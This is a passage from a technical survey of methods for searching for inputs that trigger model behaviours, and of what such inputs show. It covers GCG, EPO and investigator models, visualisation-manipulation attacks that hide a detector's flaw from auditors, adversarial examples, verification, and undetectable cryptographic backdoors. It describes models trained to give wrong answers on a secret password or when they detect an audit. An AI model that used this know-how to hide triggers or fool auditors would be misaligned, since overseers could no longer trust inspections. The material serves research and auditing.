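The fixed settings may have hurt beam search most. BEAST kept 15 texts and tried 15 extensions of each, and it stopped once the text had 20 tokens, after using less than a tenth of the allowed compute. In Cardoso's study, BEAST kept 128 texts and tried 32 extensions of each. The beam searches ranked higher at lower compute budgets because they improve quickly and then level off. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not restart them to use the remaining compute, so their low final ranks are weak evidence of what beam search could achieve with the full budget.

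### Alternatives and the access they need

Computing gradients requires the weights, which only the developer has for most leading models. Outsiders can usually send text and read the response, and some interfaces also return token probabilities. Even a gradient-free search may be impossible with this access, because it still has to compute its objective. Scoring a response with a judge model requires only the response, but computing the log-likelihood of a target text requires the probability of every token in that text. Measuring a latent requires the model's internal activations, so outsiders can't use any of these methods to search for text that excites a closed model's latents.

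| Method | Where new text comes from | What it needs, apart from the objective |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, PAL, MAC, EPO | Swaps that the gradient shortlists | The weights |
| Continuous relaxations | Gradient steps on token vectors | The weights |
| BEAST | Tokens that the target model considers likely | Probabilities for all possible next tokens |
| Beam search with a helper model | Tokens that another model considers likely | Text access |
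| RAL | Random token swaps | Text access, with input supplied as tokens |
| Random search | Random changes to short blocks of text | Text access |
| Prompted language model | Suggestions based on a description of the goal | Text access |
| Investigator model | A model trained to write prompts | Text access, but many trials for training |

PAL was originally designed for targets without accessible gradients. It takes the gradient from an open model, the proxy, and tests the candidates on the closed target. In the TROPT benchmark, the proxy was the target itself, so PAL's rank of about 3 reflects its performance with exact gradients. A different model's gradient could be much less useful, and latents have no suitable proxy because each latent belongs to one model.

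#### Beam search and random search

Beam search works well when the behaviour depends on text that is likely under the model, because it proposes only such text. But it adds tokens only at the end, so it can't repair an early mistake. For a latent that responds to a single word, the search may keep repeating that word when a different lead-in would work better. ADAPT's version therefore also inserts tokens in the middle.

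Random search changes a few neighbouring tokens at once and keeps the change if the objective improves. It can therefore make changes that would fail one token at a time, such as replacing both halves of a two-word name. But most random changes don't help, so the search needs many trials and an objective that rewards partial progress.

Thompson and colleagues compared three ways to find text that moves Pythia-12B's activations along a given direction: trying 1,024 random prompts, scanning 100 million tokens of existing text, and running EPO, which is guided by gradients. They tested 50 random directions in each of seven layers. EPO reached the highest values, and the random prompts did far worse. If the values for random prompts follow a normal distribution, finding one 7.5 standard deviations above the average would take trillions of attempts.

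The scan of existing text was much more competitive. When Thompson and colleagues counted only EPO texts about as predictable as ordinary writing, the scan did slightly better. One pass over a text collection can also record the best examples for thousands of directions, while EPO needs a separate search of about 200 seconds for each one. But EPO can find text that the collection lacks. For the "for example" neuron, EPO found combinations such as "ie example, if", and the misspelling "exmaple", which a scan would need a very large collection to find.

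#### Evolutionary search for fluent text

EPO is an evolutionary search that uses gradients. It creates variants of each text in its population through gradient-guided swaps, then selects the best variant for each of several weights on fluency.

Whether EPO beats GCG depends on how one scores them. GCG did better in Cardoso's comparison of raw activations. *ContextBench* tested 102 latents from the same model and counted only texts about as predictable as human writing. EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of those latents. This filter removed most of GCG's texts, but it doesn't fully explain the result, because EPO's average activation was higher even without it. When the objective was the average activation over the whole text instead of the peak, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even with the filter.

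The same benchmark tested whether a language model could find strongly activating text without gradients. OpenAI's GPT-4o received a description of each latent and examples of text that activated it, then was asked to write text that activated it more strongly. EPO beat GPT-4o on 97.3% of latents. In one case, GPT-4o followed a description that was misleading because the latent responded mostly to the number "1". The comparison was uneven, however, since EPO measured the activation of thousands of candidates and GPT-4o apparently received no measurements of its own attempts.

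The result reversed when the goal was easy to put into words. In one task, a short story ended with a hiker reaching a summit, and each method had to rewrite an earlier sentence so that the next word was more likely to be "injured" than "triumphant". GPT-4o produced a larger change than EPO in 87.5% of such stories. In 8 of the 20 stories that the researchers inspected, EPO had taken the shortcut of inserting the target word.

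*ContextBench* combined the two approaches in two versions of EPO, with modest gains. One gets new variants from GPT-4o every 50 steps. The other keeps the tokens that activate the latent most and periodically has a second language model rewrite most of the rest. They beat ordinary EPO on 57% and 60% of latents, respectively. The 57% is within the range that chance could produce, and the 60% is only just outside it. Together with ADAPT's results, these findings suggest that gradients and a language model's proposals are useful for finding different kinds of improvement.

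#### Trained investigator models

An investigator model learns to write prompts for a given goal. Training it takes a lot of compute, but the trained model can then suggest prompts for a new goal without another long search. Li and colleagues call this amortised inference, because the training compute is spread over many later uses. Their investigators find varied prompts for goals stated in ordinary language, which is difficult for a token search that needs a numerical objective for each goal.

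Investigators tend to produce the kinds of prompt that earned rewards in training, so they may miss strange strings that a token search would find. Li and colleagues warn that if a language model judges the results, the investigator can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Their experiments covered only single-turn conversations. They suggest that future investigators could send several prompts, use tools and examine a target's internal activations, which would make trained investigators less distinct from gradient-guided search.

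### Choosing a method

When the weights are available and the objective is differentiable, a GCG variant such as PAL or MAC is a sensible default. The gradient undervalues some useful tokens, so it is worth drawing some candidates from the model's own predictions. Splitting the budget over several starting texts is also worthwhile. Running RAL with the same budget and the same number of candidates per step will show whether the gradient helps on a given problem.

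Researchers surveying thousands of latents should scan a text collection before running any search. They can then focus separate searches on latents whose examples are unclear or whose activations seem low. If people need to read and learn from the results, EPO or one of its hybrids is better than GCG, provided the researchers decide in advance how much activation to give up for fluency.

Without access to the weights, the choice of method depends on what the interface returns. If it returns token probabilities, RAL or random search can use them to detect small improvements. If it returns only text, most small changes to a prompt won't change a judge's verdict, so when calls are limited, larger changes suggested by a language model usually work better. Training an investigator is worthwhile when there are many goals to test, but for a single goal, prompting an existing model takes far less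 work.

Some problems need a better objective instead of a better optimiser. *ContextBench* trained models to give wrong answers whenever a prompt contained a secret password, then searched for text that made wrong answers likely. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%, but neither found a password of two or three tokens, probably because part of a password has no effect on the answer. Another model gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that it was being audited, and EPO never recovered this trigger when the objective used only the model's answers. *ContextBench* then trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to recognise the trigger and used the classifier's direction as the objective. Nearly all of the texts that EPO found with this objective produced wrong answers, but building it required examples of the trigger that the search was meant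 to find.

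## Deciding what a found input shows about the model

When a search succeeds, one forward pass on the input it found proves that the model produces the behaviour searched for on that input. For example, CaffeNet labels a certain image of coloured speckle a bell pepper. People usually want to conclude more, such as what the "bell pepper" unit detects, or that the network relies on speckle when it classifies photographs, but each of these further claims needs its own evidence.

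| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model behaves this way on this input | A forward pass on the exact input |
| A unit detects a certain pattern | New natural inputs with the pattern excite the unit, and similar ones without it don't |
| The model does the same on ordinary inputs | Ordinary inputs that produce the behaviour, or signs that the model processes them as it processed the found input |
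| Users will meet the behaviour | Data on how often people send such inputs, by accident or on purpose |

Whether users are likely to enter a found input depends on who they are. Almost no one will type by chance a string of gibberish that stops a chatbot from refusing requests, but once someone publishes the string, thousands of people can paste it.

### Networks altered to show arbitrary pictures

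In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call a visualisation method unreliable if two units can have the same visualisation but behave differently on relevant test data. They altered two image classifiers to show that this can happen.

In Inception-V1, they built a "fooling circuit" from six units. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. Unit E is a separately trained classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With k as a very large constant, the other three units work like this:

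B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

E is 1 for a photograph, so B is zero and A equals F. E is 0 for a synthetic image, so C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but a search for the image that activates it most produces a donut. E can easily tell the two kinds of image apart because a visualisation starts as random noise and doesn't look like a photograph at any step. E classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly.

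Geirhos and colleagues copied the circuit for every unit in the last layer, so that each unit's visualisation showed what a different unit responds to. They could also make the visualisations show a picture of their choice, such as the Mona Lisa. Altering the whole last layer reduced accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their alteration of ResNet-50 needed no classifier. To each unit's output they added a term computed by a ReLU with a strongly negative bias. Photographs never excite the unit enough to switch this term on, but visualisations do, because activation maximisation usually reaches much higher activations than photographs do. After the change, the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy was unchanged.

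Both alterations require someone who can change the network, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that this may rarely be realistic. Such manipulation matters most for audits, since a company could give a regulator a network whose visualisations hide what its units do. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise auditors not to rely on visualisations of a network that someone else trained.

### How an unaltered network processes visualisations

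Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether something similar happens in an unaltered network. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They made visualisations for the last layer of Inception-V1, where each unit's class is known, and compared activations layer by layer using rank correlation.

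The results are on a scale where 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, visualisations scored close to 0, so a cat visualisation was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizza were. The similarity rose in the last third, where the search was directly raising the class score.

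Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This is a stronger claim than their data support, since the data show only that visualisations and natural images produce different overall patterns of activation. Photographs of cats often share backgrounds, such as a sofa or a garden, while a visualisation may contain only repeated cat parts. The visualisation could activate the few units that matter most for recognising cats, yet its activations across the whole layer could still correlate poorly with those from photographs. Comparing only the units that contribute most to the "cat" score would test this. The result also covers just one visualisation method on one network's output units.

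The check is still useful because it needs only forward passes and gives a number for comparing methods. Geirhos and colleagues describe passing it as necessary but not sufficient, so a method that passes could still mislead in other ways.

### Predicting a unit's response from its maximum

A better search cannot fully solve the problem, because a function's highest point reveals little about its other values. Suppose a unit has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

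f(x) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

where w is an unknown number between 0 and 1. Whatever w is, the lowest output is 0 at (0, 0) and the highest is 1 at (1, 1). A perfect visualisation would therefore be the same for w = 0.01 and w = 0.99. At (1, 0), however, the unit with w = 0.01 outputs 0.01 and the one with w = 0.99 outputs 0.99.

Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume a perfect search that returns the inputs with the lowest and highest activation, together with both values. Someone who always guesses that an input's activation is halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks, no way of using the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error, because for any unit there is another with the same visualisations for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range. The visualisations can't even guarantee a correct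 answer about whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The same holds for networks trained in the usual way, and for functions known to be convex or to rise steadily with each input. Guarantees are possible for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input. If there is a small known limit on how steeply the function can change, the visualisations can at least show whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

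These worst-case results require good predictions on every possible input, including noise, and allow any network in the class, however unusual. Networks trained on photographs are far from arbitrary, and a visualisation full of feathers may predict quite well which photographs activate a unit. The theorem rules out a guarantee that such predictions are accurate, so researchers have to measure their accuracy. Looking instead at a few photographs that strongly activate the unit doesn't avoid the problem, because an unknown function can take any values between a finite number of known points.

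A single picture can also leave out much of how a unit behaves. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search on 12 output units of a ResNet-50 trained for robustness, starting from ten strongly activating photographs for each unit. One version of the search moved far from the photograph while keeping the unit's activation the same. Another silenced the unit while staying fairly close to the photograph. A researcher could not predict either result from the starting photograph alone.

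### Gradient slingshots

The fooling circuit adds parts to the network that an auditor could find by inspecting its architecture. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, achieved a similar effect by changing only the weights.

Their method uses the fact that a visualisation search starts from noise and passes through images unlike any photograph. An attacker who knows the usual starting points can reshape the unit's response along the route from there to a chosen target image. Let q be the variables that the search adjusts, such as the strengths of waves in the image, and let q* be their values for the target. Along the route, the attacker trains the unit to compute

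f(q) = C − (γ/2)‖q* − q‖²

where C and γ are constants. This function has a single peak, at the target, and its gradient is γ(q* − q), which always points there. A gradient step of size ε multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − εγ. If εγ is 0.1, only about 0.5% of the distance remains after 50 steps. Bareeva and colleagues call the area around the starting points the slingshot zone, the area around the target the landing zone, and the region connecting them the tunnel.

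The attacker fine-tunes the network on a weighted sum of two losses. The manipulation loss compares the unit's gradients at random points in the tunnel with the target gradients. The preservation loss compares the fine-tuned network's activations on ordinary images with those of the original network, and for large datasets it needs only 0.1% to 10% of the images. A weight α sets how much the preservation loss counts.

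In one test, Bareeva and colleagues changed the "wolf spider" unit of ResNet-50 so that its visualisation would resemble a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. The similarity scores below compare CLIP's internal representations of the two images, averaged over 100 searches:

| Weight on preservation, α | ImageNet accuracy | Similarity of the visualisation to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.1% | 0.53 |
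| 0.90 | 76.1% | 0.53 |
| 0.64 | 75.1% | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 71.5% | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 22.0% | 0.60 |

With α at 0.64, the attack reduced accuracy by one percentage point, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. The visualisations showed the dog's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the whole composition. In tests on small images, the copies were nearly exact. Larger networks were easier to manipulate without obvious damage. Among 16 networks of different sizes, accuracy fell by 51 percentage points in the smallest and by 2.3 in the deepest and widest, which also copied the target more closely.

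Bareeva and colleagues also tested a case in which someone has a reason to hide a flaw. They trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP, with every assault rifle deliberately labelled as harmless. Before the attack, a visualisation of the "assault rifle" direction clearly showed a rifle, which could have led an auditor to the flaw. After the attack, the visualisation showed a penguin, but the detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless and recognised 98.0% of other weapons, down from 99.3%.

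#### Detecting the manipulation

Repeating the search from other random starts would probably not reveal the attack. The scores from the 100 searches on the wolf spider unit had a standard deviation of only about 0.02, because all of the searches started in the slingshot zone. A search that starts from a photograph might escape the attack, since the proof that the search reaches the target applies only to searches that start in that zone. The proof also assumes plain gradient steps, but in experiments the attack worked with Adam and random transformations too.

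As a defence, Bareeva and colleagues propose looking at the natural images that activate the unit most. The attack has to keep responses to ordinary images nearly unchanged, or the network's performance would suffer. About 91 of the 100 strongest images for the rifle direction were therefore the same before and after the attack, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 were the same, although the strongest image after the attack showed a Dalmatian.

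An auditor normally can't compare a network with its unaltered version, but it is suspicious if a unit's visualisation shows a penguin while the photographs that activate it most show rifles. Finding this mismatch requires a collection of photographs that includes rifles. The test could also fail against a different attack, because Nanfack and colleagues showed in earlier work that fine-tuning can change which natural images activate a unit most.

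### Artefacts or features

Most strange inputs come from networks that nobody has manipulated, and researchers disagree about what these inputs reveal. Some think they are artefacts. They argue that the network never trained on anything like these inputs, so its output on them is arbitrary and has little to do with how it handles photographs. Others think the inputs contain patterns that the network also uses in ordinary photographs, where people don't notice them.

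#### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The best-known evidence that the patterns are real comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Their experiment had five steps:

1. Train a standard classifier on ordinary images.
2. Choose a new label for each training image.
3. Alter the image very slightly, using its gradient, until the classifier gives the new label.
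4. Store the altered image with that label. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on this collection, then test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

If the alterations only exploited quirks of the original classifier, the new one should learn nothing from them that helps with ordinary images. It learned a great deal:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
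|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label determined by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has small images in ten classes, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The changes to these images had a Euclidean length of 0.5, or about two grey levels per colour value.

The last row is the strongest evidence. For example, every cat in that training set might be labeled "deer". A classifier that learned from the visible cats would also call the cats in the test images deer and get almost everything wrong. The trained classifier reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned from the alterations.

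The random-label result is weaker, because the alterations might add faint traces of the new class's ordinary, visible features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agree in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that this can happen, and say they designed the other training set partly to rule it out.

Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because they predict the label but a small change to the image can reverse them. Different networks may learn the same non-robust features, which would explain why the same altered image often fools several networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images, and the original classifier's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from those images.

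#### Alterations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a different search finds alterations without this property. At each step, he followed the gradient that pushed one classifier towards the wrong label, combined with gradients that kept ten other classifiers on the right label. The search therefore favoured changes that affected only the one network. He compared the results with those of ordinary projected gradient search, allowing changes of up to 8/255:

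| | Ordinary search | Nakkiran's search |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images that fooled the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Altered images that fooled a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the mislabelled set | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the wrong labels after the same training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A classifier trained on Nakkiran's images learned mostly from what a person would see in them, so it reproduced the wrong labels. Even with the ordinary search, the wrong labels had more influence than the alterations (40.4% compared with 23.7%). Ilyas and colleagues report the opposite in their experiment, so which has more influence seems to depend on how large the alterations are and how they are limited.

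Nakkiran also built a task with no hidden patterns to find, telling almost entirely black images from almost entirely white ones. A simple classifier can do this perfectly even if every pixel changes by 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. He gave 10% of the training images the wrong label and trained a network until it had memorised nearly all of them. Changes of 0.01 could then reverse almost every answer. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

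Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also point out that Nakkiran's images don't fool new networks and that new networks learn nothing from training on them. This fits their claim that the images that fool new networks are also the ones networks can learn from.

#### Telling the two kinds apart

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabelled-image experiment, with accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10, and then measured how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of the target network from different random starts and measured how much each alteration changed the copies' average output. They then divided that change by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the output changes as if the image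 had changed class, and a value near 0 means it hardly changes.

When the allowed change was limited to 3/255, 39.6% of successful alterations scored below 0.1, so they were mostly quirks of one network. That share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, probably because quirks take less change to exploit, while an ordinary gradient search tends to produce patterns that predict the label once it has room to create them.

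Crawford and colleagues also found a test that needs no extra networks. They altered the found images with the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. With a limit of 16/255, images from an ordinary search kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Images from Nakkiran's search kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the original label.

Even a pattern that many networks share may be useful only for one kind of task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, made images that look like noise to people but contain the features that a standard classifier uses. They trained four kinds of network on these images and measured how well each could classify, as a fraction of what it achieved with the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, an ordinary classifier reached 0.645, but a diffusion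 model, which learns to remove noise from images, reached 0.141. With images based on a robust classifier's features, the figures were 0.880 and 0.861. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one type of training.

This limits what we can learn from the patterns about the visual world but not about the classifier, since a shortcut that only classifiers use is still part of how they work. The features also came from a classifier, which may have biased the comparison in favour of classifier training.

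A found input's strange appearance is therefore not enough reason to dismiss it. If the input survives ordinary transformations and has the same effect on retrained copies of the model, it probably contains patterns that the model also uses for ordinary images. But most of this evidence concerns slightly altered photographs. A visualisation built from noise is much further from the training data, and the low similarities that Geirhos and colleagues measured are a reason for more caution.

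### Testing the images on real neurons

Neuroscientists have tested found images on a system other than the one they searched. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used an artificial network to model how recorded sites in V4, an area in the middle of the macaque visual system, respond to images. According to MIT News, the group trained such models on more than a million labelled images. No one can compute a gradient through a monkey's brain, so the researchers optimised images on the model, then showed them to the monkeys and measured the responses.

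The images pushed most of the targeted neural sites beyond their highest activity for natural images, which should not have happened if the images had exploited quirks of the model. Making one site very active while keeping its neighbours quiet was harder. The images achieved this only partly, although Bashivan and colleagues describe the control as better than any earlier method had achieved.

This is stronger evidence than a successful test on a retrained copy, because a brain differs from the model far more than two copies of a network differ from each other. It shows that an optimised image can contain information about what drives a neuron, but it doesn't show what the neuron does in everyday vision, since the aim was to exceed natural activity. The result also depends on a good model, because a poor one could produce images that the neurons don't respond to.

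Later work runs the search without a model of the neuron. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* describes experiments in which a generator network creates images and responses measured in the brain guide the next ones, without gradients. The generator can still limit what the search finds, as it does in activation maximisation.

Other studies have extended image synthesis to models of different brain areas. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* optimised images from noise to raise the predicted response of individual voxels, the small volumes that brain imaging measures. It did not constrain the images to look natural, because such constraints can make the result less faithful to the model. Voxels from the same area produced images with similar visual properties. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural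 Networks* used a generator and an evolutionary search to raise the predicted responses of models of the amygdala. In both cases, the predicted responses are only model outputs, and testing them as Bashivan and colleagues did would require showing the images to people and measuring their brain responses.

Responses to natural images also show why one optimised image can mislead researchers about a neuron. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. The neuron may detect a smaller visual feature that all three share. An optimised image could help to identify that feature, but a researcher who saw only a many-legged shape might wrongly conclude that the neuron detects centipedes.

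### Checks, in order

The checks below start with those that take the least work. The early ones test whether the effect is real and repeatable, and the later ones test an explanation of it.

1. Round or re-tokenise the input and run it again. If the claim is about users, the test should follow the route that a user's input would take. An image should pass through the same resizing and file compression, and a text should go through the normal interface with the usual instructions in front of it. If the model samples its responses, the test should also record how often the behaviour appears.

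2. Repeat the search from other starts. For an image, these should include photographs as well as noise, because a manipulated network may lead every noise start to the same picture. If ten searches end at ten different patterns, no single one describes the unit. Flips, crops and, where possible, retrained copies then help to show whether an input depends on a quirk of one set of weights.

3. Delete parts. For a ten-token text, removing each token in turn takes ten forward passes, and a large drop in the objective suggests that the token matters. This can miss parts that duplicate each other. Suppose a latent responds to either "recipe" or "ingredients", and the text contains both. Removing one changes nothing, so neither seems important. A better procedure keeps each deletion that leaves most of the activation, say 90%, and continues until no more are possible. The remaining tokens should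 then produce the effect in ordinary sentences too. For images, one can cover a patch at a time, but a grey square is itself an unusual pattern. Repeating the test with a blurred patch, or one from another photograph, helps to separate the effect of the deletion from the effect of the replacement.

4. Compare the input with the strongest natural examples. If they show something different from the optimised input, the unit may respond to several patterns, the search may have found an artefact, or someone may have manipulated the network. If they are similar, comparing activations in earlier layers, as Geirhos and colleagues did, can show whether the network also processes them similarly. It's worth including examples with moderate activation, because the strongest ones may all show the same thing even when the unit responds to more.

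5. Predict the responses to new natural inputs. The researcher writes down an explanation, such as "this unit detects feathers", and collects inputs that played no part in forming it. For each pair of inputs, someone who hasn't seen the activations uses the explanation to predict which one will excite the unit more. Guessing would get 15 or more of 20 pairs right only about 2% of the time. For the behaviour of a whole model, the equivalent is to predict which ordinary prompts will produce it. The pairs should include near misses, such as a feather duster and a bird whose feathers are out of view, because easy pairs of birds and cars would also support the wrong explanation that the unit detects birds.

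## Deciding what a failed search shows, and how rare a behaviour is

A failed search shows only that the inputs it tried don't produce the behaviour. How much this reveals about other inputs depends on how the search chose the ones it tried.

Suppose a researcher draws 65,536 prompts at random from a fixed distribution, runs the model on each, and never sees the behaviour. If the behaviour occurs on a fraction p of such prompts, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^65,536. That chance is 5% when p is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the frequency is below about 1 in 22,000. When N samples contain no cases and N is large, the 95% bound is roughly 3/N.

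This bound still allows up to 46 cases a day in a service that receives a million prompts daily. It also covers only prompts from the distribution that the researcher sampled, so it does not apply to users who write prompts to provoke the behaviour.

A gradient search that tries 65,536 inputs and finds nothing gives no bound on how often the behaviour occurs, because each input is a modification of an earlier one and not an independent draw from a distribution of interest. Such a search can also miss inputs that exist. EPO and GCG, for example, never found the two- and three-token passwords in *ContextBench*. Masked gradients, a poor objective or too few restarts can cause the same failure.

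A failed search is still some evidence that there is nothing to find if the researcher knows how often the search succeeds when a target exists. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden trigger. If the search finds 90% of triggers of this kind, one failure lowers that chance to 9%. If it finds 5.1% of them, as EPO did with one-token passwords, one failure lowers it only to 49%. The researcher can measure the success rate by training triggers into copies of the model and searching for them, but that rate applies to the real trigger only if it is about as easy to find as the planted ones.

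### What a proof can add

Formal verification tries to prove that no input in a given set produces the behaviour. It calculates with ranges of inputs instead of single points. The two-neuron function is small enough to verify by hand:

J(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 6·ReLU(x₁ − 2)

Let both inputs lie between −0.5 and 2.5, as before. The gradient search with steps of 0.6 found no value of J above 6.2. Over this square, x₁ − x₂ + 1 is at most 4, so the first term is at most 8. The second term never increases J, so J never exceeds 8.

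This bound is too high because it uses x₁ = 2.5 for the first term and x₁ ≤ 2 for the second. Splitting the square at x₁ = 2 removes the inconsistency. On the left, the second neuron is off and J is at most 2 × 3.5 = 7. On the right, both neurons are on, so J = −4x₁ − 2x₂ + 14, which is also at most 7. So no allowed input scores above 7.

Each split on a neuron doubles the number of cases, so a network with n undecided neurons may need 2ⁿ cases. Practical tools compute good bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN works this way and runs the calculations on a graphics processor. It won the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A tool in the competition earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores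 nothing if it runs out of time, which leaves the question open.

One set of problems in the competition consists largely of images on which gradient search failed. Its designers took two small vision transformers and allowed each colour value to change by up to 1/255. They removed images for which projected gradient search, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, found an adversarial example, and images that a simple verifier could prove safe. They kept 100 of the remaining images for each network and gave the tools 100 seconds per image. A tool that solves one of these problems either proves that no adversarial example exists within the allowed changes or finds one that the gradient search missed.

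These transformers have only two or three layers and label about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. A sentence classifier in the same competition has about 4,000 parameters. VGG-16, an image classifier in the competition, has 138 million, but the difficulty of verification also depends on how much of the input can change, and some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. Even Gemma 2 2B has more than ten times as many parameters as VGG-16.

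With text, a verifier that bounds the model's output over a range of embeddings also covers all the points between tokens, so it may fail to prove something that is true of every real text. It also needs the behaviour written as a formula. For "encourages self-harm", the closest available formula is a judge model's score, and a proof about that score may not hold for the behaviour itself where the judge is wrong.

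Even a completed proof may not describe the program exactly. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network. If an input is very close to the boundary of a property, the order of the calculations can affect whether it counts as a counterexample.

### Inputs that exist but stay out of reach

Some searches fail because finding the input would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) founded this line of research. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly adds a backdoor, so that a tiny change to an application, such as different final digits in the loan amount, gets it approved. The company could then sell this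 change to applicants.

The first construction works on any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. Someone who can only query the classifier can't feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. Seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help them make new ones either.

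A backdoor is undetectable if nobody can tell the altered network from an unaltered one, and unfindable if nobody without the key can produce an input that triggers it. These properties are separate. For example, a backdoor built with the signature construction can be detectable but unfindable, because someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check but couldn't forge a signature.

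Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors into two simple kinds of network that are undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. They concluded that if a training method that always produced perfectly robust classifiers could be backdoored this way, a dishonest trainer could supply a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one.

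But even if a backdoor is undetectable, someone without the key may be able to find adversarial examples as strong as the backdoor's. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the 2022 paper did not analyse this possibility. For one of the 2022 constructions, such a person can efficiently find stronger examples.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a backdoor can have both properties in deep networks that meet three constraints:

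1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random, normally distributed numbers, which training leaves unchanged. It compresses n inputs to a smaller number m.
2. In the remaining layers, small changes cannot become very large, and large changes cannot become very small. The mathematical term is bi-Lipschitz.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the values from 0 to 255 in an ordinary image.

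Their backdoor produces δ-collisions, which are pairs of different inputs x and x′ for which the network's outputs differ by at most δ in Euclidean distance. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, a collision leaves the output almost unchanged. In a system that compares images by their output vectors, a collision could produce a false match.

#### Why whole numbers matter

Without the third constraint, collisions would be easy to find. A compressing matrix has fewer outputs than inputs, so linear algebra always provides a nonzero change that leaves every output exactly the same. Consider a first layer with three inputs and one output, given by the row (0.31, 0.94, 1.27). The change (0.94, −0.31, 0) has no effect, because

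0.31 × 0.94 + 0.94 × (−0.31) = 0

If each input can change only by −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible changes. Leaving out the zero change and treating opposite changes as one leaves 13:

| Inputs changed | Possible sizes of the change in the output |
|---|---|
| One | 0.31, 0.94, 1.27 |
| Two | 0.33, 0.63, 0.96, 1.25, 1.58, 2.21 |
| Three | 0.02, 0.64, 1.90, 2.52 |

None gives an exact collision, but (1, 1, −1) comes close, changing the output by 0.02. Rounding the exact solution over the real numbers, (0.94, −0.31, 0), does not find it. Rounding gives (1, 0, 0), which changes the output by 0.31. The layer is linear, so its gradient is exact, and gradient masking is not the cause of the difficulty.

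There are only 13 changes to check with three inputs, but about 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ with 100, and cryptographers believe that no shortcut makes the larger search feasible in general. Bogdanov and colleagues assume that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no efficient solution in the worst case. Many new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers rely on the same kind of assumption. If the lattice assumption holds, no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially, including any gradient search, can find close collisions in these networks, even with access to all the weights.

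#### Planting the backdoor and measuring its strength

The dishonest trainer avoids the search by choosing the answer first. They pick a random list z of n entries, each 1 or −1. They then draw each row of the matrix A at random, on the condition that its product with z is almost zero. For any input x,

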